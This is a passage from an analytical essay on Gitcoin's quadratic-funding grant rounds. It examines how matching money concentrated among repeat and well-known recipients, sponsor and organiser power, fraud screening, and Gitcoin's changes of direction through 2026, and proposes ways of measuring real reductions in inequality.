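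In round 6 Gitcoin tried to make income steadier by also counting a third of each gift from the previous round. *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, also by Buterin, compares the results with what the ordinary formula would have paid:

| Project | Round 5 match | Round 6, ordinary formula | Round 6, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Hat Hacking | $15,704 | $3,676 | $5,728 |
| The Commons Stack | $6,497 | $1,711 | $2,426 |
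| Week in Ethereum News | $10,054 | $7,659 | $8,621 |
| MetaCartel | $3,232 | $1,797 | $2,211 |
| EIP-1559 Community Fund | $0 | $45,030 | $35,578 |

The carry-over reduced the drop in earlier recipients' funding, but it also cut the match for the newcomer, a fund for changing Ethereum's transaction fees, by 21%. Buterin recommended dropping the rule because a project that wants a steady income can save some of the money from a good round.

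The table also gives limited evidence about a × b. Week in Ethereum News had 3.1 times MetaCartel's match in round 5 and would have had 4.3 times as much in round 6 under the ordinary formula, so its lead was growing. White Hat Hacking's lead over the Commons Stack shrank from 2.4 times to 2.1. Four projects are too few to draw a conclusion from, and a newsletter that is simply better would also stay ahead.

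About half of the top ten projects in round 9 were new to the list, or roughly 40% not counting projects that had only changed category. Turnover had been similar since round 6. Buterin considered this healthy, though he called that a subjective judgement. The list was still far from random, because five or six projects returned each round, whereas drawing ten by lot from a category of 200 would bring back one every two rounds on average.

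Two different programmes can also have the same turnover. If every member of the top ten has a 50% chance of staying each round, only about 6% will have kept their places through four further rounds. If five projects hold permanent places and the other five change every round, half will have kept theirs. To distinguish the two, organisers would have to follow the same projects for several rounds instead of comparing each round with the last.

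Over a longer period, repeat recipients took a large share of the money. Cervone's *A longitudinal assessment of Gitcoin Grants impact on open source developer activity* covers 50 software projects that took part in at least five rounds between 2019 and 2023. They received $9.4 million, almost a quarter of the money shared among more than 3,000 projects. Frequent applications only partly explain this. Even if all 50 had entered all 19 rounds, each would have averaged about $9,900 a round, compared with about $2,100 per application for the whole programme.

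Those projects grew from three full-time developers in 2018 to 69. Cervone asks whether the grants caused this growth or the projects were already popular and used Gitcoin to raise money from their popularity. The data can't show which, because they include no similar projects that went without grants. Cervone also chose projects that had lasted, so the sample excludes abandoned ones.

Gitcoin's *Evolving Together* (2024) reports that 59% of the open-source projects in round 19 returned for round 20, while the number of new projects more than doubled. Total funding and the number of projects both roughly doubled, so mean funding per project stayed about the same, but the median rose from $993 to $1,511. That suggests a somewhat more even split, perhaps because Gitcoin had replaced one large round with four smaller ones. Still, 27 of the 326 projects received half the money, and the number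 of new projects doesn't show how much of it went to them.

An established name can matter even more when donors don't know the field. In 2020 Gitcoin ran a special category for projects that helped Black communities. Black Girls CODE had taken part in several earlier rounds, while the other projects were new to Gitcoin, and it received more than 80% of the matching funds. Buterin thought familiarity was the main reason, but added that programmers understand teaching people to code better than they understand bail funds.

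### Whether donors drop projects that don't deliver

One round organiser interviewed by Miller and colleagues expected donors to abandon projects that didn't deliver. If donors do this, a would be high for good projects and low for bad ones, and repeated rounds would gradually correct early mistakes.

Turnover alone doesn't prove this. The Twitter account that did so well in round 4 fell from $13,813 to $5,350 in round 5. Its supporters had given to reward years of past work, felt they had given enough, and moved on to thank somebody else. Buterin doesn't report that they were disappointed. Donors who thank one person after another spread money around, but they would drop a good project as readily as a bad one.

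Donors may also lack the knowledge to punish failure. In each of the rounds Gitcoin reviewed in 2024, more than half of the donors had never given before, so most hadn't watched a project spend its last grant. In round 5, Gitcoin let people make negative contributions, which counted against a project, but hardly anyone did. Some donors disliked the option so much that they gave money to every project that had received a negative contribution.

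Cervone found it hard to name projects that did well at first and then quickly became inactive. That is reassuring about the winners' quality, but it also leaves few failures that could show how donors react. Organisers can instead check for themselves whether projects deliver. Gitcoin's *Case Studies* describes a programme that funded 18 projects in 2024 and, in 2025, rewarded the nine that could show results. Later funding therefore depended on completed work, but evaluators judged that work instead of donors.

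### Equal matches and unequal incomes

The division of a matching pool can look fairly even while total income is far from it. The three leading technical projects in Gitcoin's round 5 are an example:

| Project | Donations | Match | Total | Share of match | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samczsun | $4,631 | $15,704 | $20,335 | 48% | 18% |
| Arboreum | $16,084 | $9,046 | $25,130 | 28% | 22% |
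| 1inch.exchange | $58,566 | $7,893 | $66,459 | 24% | 59% |

The Gini coefficient is 0.16 for the match and 0.27 for total income. 1inch, a cryptocurrency exchange service, had the smallest match and by far the largest income, mostly from one donor. Quadratic funding worked as intended here, since it gave little public money to a project with a rich backer. But ranking the three projects by match alone would put them in the wrong order for total income.

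Income from outside the round can widen the gap further. Maskbook had launched its own currency and was wealthy by round 9, but it still had an open grant application. It withdrew after complaints, and the team said it had forgotten to close the grant.

### One owner behind several projects

Suppose ten projects each receive 10% of a pool, so the Gini coefficient across projects is zero. If one team runs four of them, it receives 40%, and the coefficient across the seven owners is 0.26. The team may have good reasons for running four projects, and it doesn't need fake donors to get this share. But results pages usually list projects, not owners, so readers can't see this concentration.

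In round 20, Gitcoin asked applicants for their team members' wallet addresses, the account numbers used to receive cryptocurrency, to identify people who had received grants before. The addresses appeared in public applications, and after complaints Gitcoin promised not to publish them again. It also decided that it didn't need an address from every team member.

Some overlaps between organisers and recipients are public. Gitcoin's own development fund competed in Gitcoin's rounds and received over $13,000 in round 4, according to HackerNoon's *A Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 4*. It was still among the top recipients in round 9. Buterin had earlier complained that the fund got too little, and the money paid for a service that all the projects used, but competing for the money also gave Gitcoin an interest in the rules of its own rounds.

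Sponsors could acquire a similar interest by investing in the projects they fund. Gitcoin told its stakeholders that investing in the most successful past recipients, instead of giving them grants, could have returned 100 to 300 times the money. Early in 2026, the DAO's chief of staff proposed in *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* that the DAO share in the gains of the projects it funds, partly through loans that can turn into ownership. Ten companies could then look independent in a list of grants while part of their profits went to the same investor. Between April and June, however, the DAO moved about $115,000 of that quarter's $125,000 budget for outside ventures into building its own product.

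### Equal donors and powerful sponsors

Quadratic funding gives donors influence over how a matching pool is divided, but sponsors decide which projects may enter, how to calculate the match and whether to hold another round. If sponsors admit only ten projects, even an equal split gives the excluded projects no money from the pool.

This became an issue as early as round 4, when $24 of matching money from Ethereum organisations went to a promoter of Ethereum Classic, a rival network. Nothing in the formula prevented it. Buterin suggested screening projects through an appointed board or a vote of Ethereum's coin holders. A board would put a few people in charge of eligibility, while a coin vote would give the richest holders the most say. Quadratic funding would start only after this screening.

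Organisers also decide whose donations count. In round 9 Gitcoin's software flagged over 15% of donations as probably fraudulent, and the company kept its methods secret so that cheats couldn't adapt. Buterin saw no easy alternative, but worried about "a closed group twiddling with the outputs". Gitcoin avoided the problem in that round by calculating every project's match with and without the suspicious donations and paying the higher amount, which cost it about $33,000.

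In the twenty-fourth season, in October 2025, organisers had more discretion. Gitcoin appointed people to run each area of funding, and they chose between quadratic funding and several other rules. A proposal for that season on the governance site Goverland let one organiser reduce or withdraw Gitcoin's matching commitment. Such powers may be justified, for example to protect the pool from a badly run round, but a Gini coefficient for the payouts can't measure them.

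### Gitcoin's changes of direction

Donors once supplied a large part of the money in Gitcoin's rounds. By Cervone's figures, they added 83 cents to each dollar of matching money in the first four rounds, $1.23 at the peak in 2020 and 2021, and about 65 cents in the following six rounds. In the two Giveth rounds of late 2025 they added 12 cents. As donations shrink relative to the pool, projects depend more on the sponsor's plans, and those plans changed several times in little more than a year:

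| Date | What Gitcoin funded or planned to fund | How |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Open-source software and community projects | Quadratic funding, and rewards for past work |
| October 2025 | Six areas, including developer tools and privacy | Quadratic funding and four other methods |
| Early 2026 (proposal) | "d/acc", technology that favours defence over attack | Selected projects, with payment in stages |
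| July 2026 (plan) | Local jobs, mutual aid and meeting places | A first round in October, with quadratic funding among the possible tools |

Money was one reason. In 2025 Gitcoin closed Grants Lab, the unit that made its grant software, because costs had exceeded revenue for some time (Gitcoin, 2025). It also looked for other sponsors. Gitcoin's *Announcing* (2025) lists $1.175 million of its own money for the October rounds and $632,500 from partners, or 35% of the total. A later Gitcoin strategy paper puts the outside share at 54%, perhaps because it counts money that arrived later, and sets a target of 60 to 70% for 2026. More sponsors would make the programme less dependent on any one of them, but each may want a say in how its money is spent.

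Gitcoin DAO reported that it still had about $10.2 million in July 2026, enough for ten open-source rounds as large as the one in spring 2024. But it had decided to spend the money elsewhere and was building an app to help people, especially professionals who had lost work to AI, find jobs and support in their own towns. MathildaDV wrote that funding would follow this change and move away from Ethereum and open-source software.

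Delegates of Gitcoin's token holders approved the budget for this new direction. Past donors had no vote unless they also held tokens, and Pahari and colleagues had found that delegation concentrated power more at Gitcoin than at any other DAO they studied. The new purpose may well do more good than the old one, but Gitcoin still made its largest decision through a token-based vote, even though its programme weakens the link between money and influence in each round.

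A sponsor's departure hurts small projects most. Suppose a leading project earns $100,000 from customers, a small one earns $2,000, and each gets a $10,000 match. The leader has 90% of their combined income. If the matching stops, the leader's income falls by 9% and the small project's by 83%, and the leader's share rises to 98%. Even a partial withdrawal can affect other funding rounds. Gitcoin notes that when it ran no open-source round of its own in mid-2024, organisers of separate rounds for climate projects and civic research saw donations fall.

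### Telling a real reduction from a hidden one

Organisers could publish every applicant's total income for the year, including sales, investment and other grants, next to its match. If the top tenth's share of the match falls while its share of total income stays the same, the rule has changed only a small part of projects' income. The figures should also include past applicants that have since left, because a field can look more equal when unsuccessful projects drop out of the data.

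They could then calculate the same shares by ultimate owner, counting projects with the same team, parent company or controlling investor as one. Applicants could give this information to an auditor in confidence, which would avoid the objections to Gitcoin's public wallet addresses.

The share of money that newcomers receive matters more than how many of them enter. If half of the projects in a round are new but receive 5% of the money, the round is harder to enter than it looks from the list of participants. It would also help to track how many of each year's entrants reach the top tenth, and how many of the projects they replace there had held their places for years. In 2025 Gitcoin named retention and concentration as measures to keep tracking, but a year later it was replacing the programme.

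The hardest test is the recipients' market share several years later. A Gitcoin grant of about $50,000 helped 1inch's founders build a service that has since handled over $250 billion in trades. This could mean that the grant opened the market to a challenger or that it helped create the next dominant company. To find out, researchers would need the market shares of 1inch and its rivals before and after the grant, and similar figures for projects that narrowly missed one. Part of the record became harder to reach in 2025, when Gitcoin closed its grant software. The site for browsing past projects stopped working, and Gitcoin referred people who needed the data to an outside archive.
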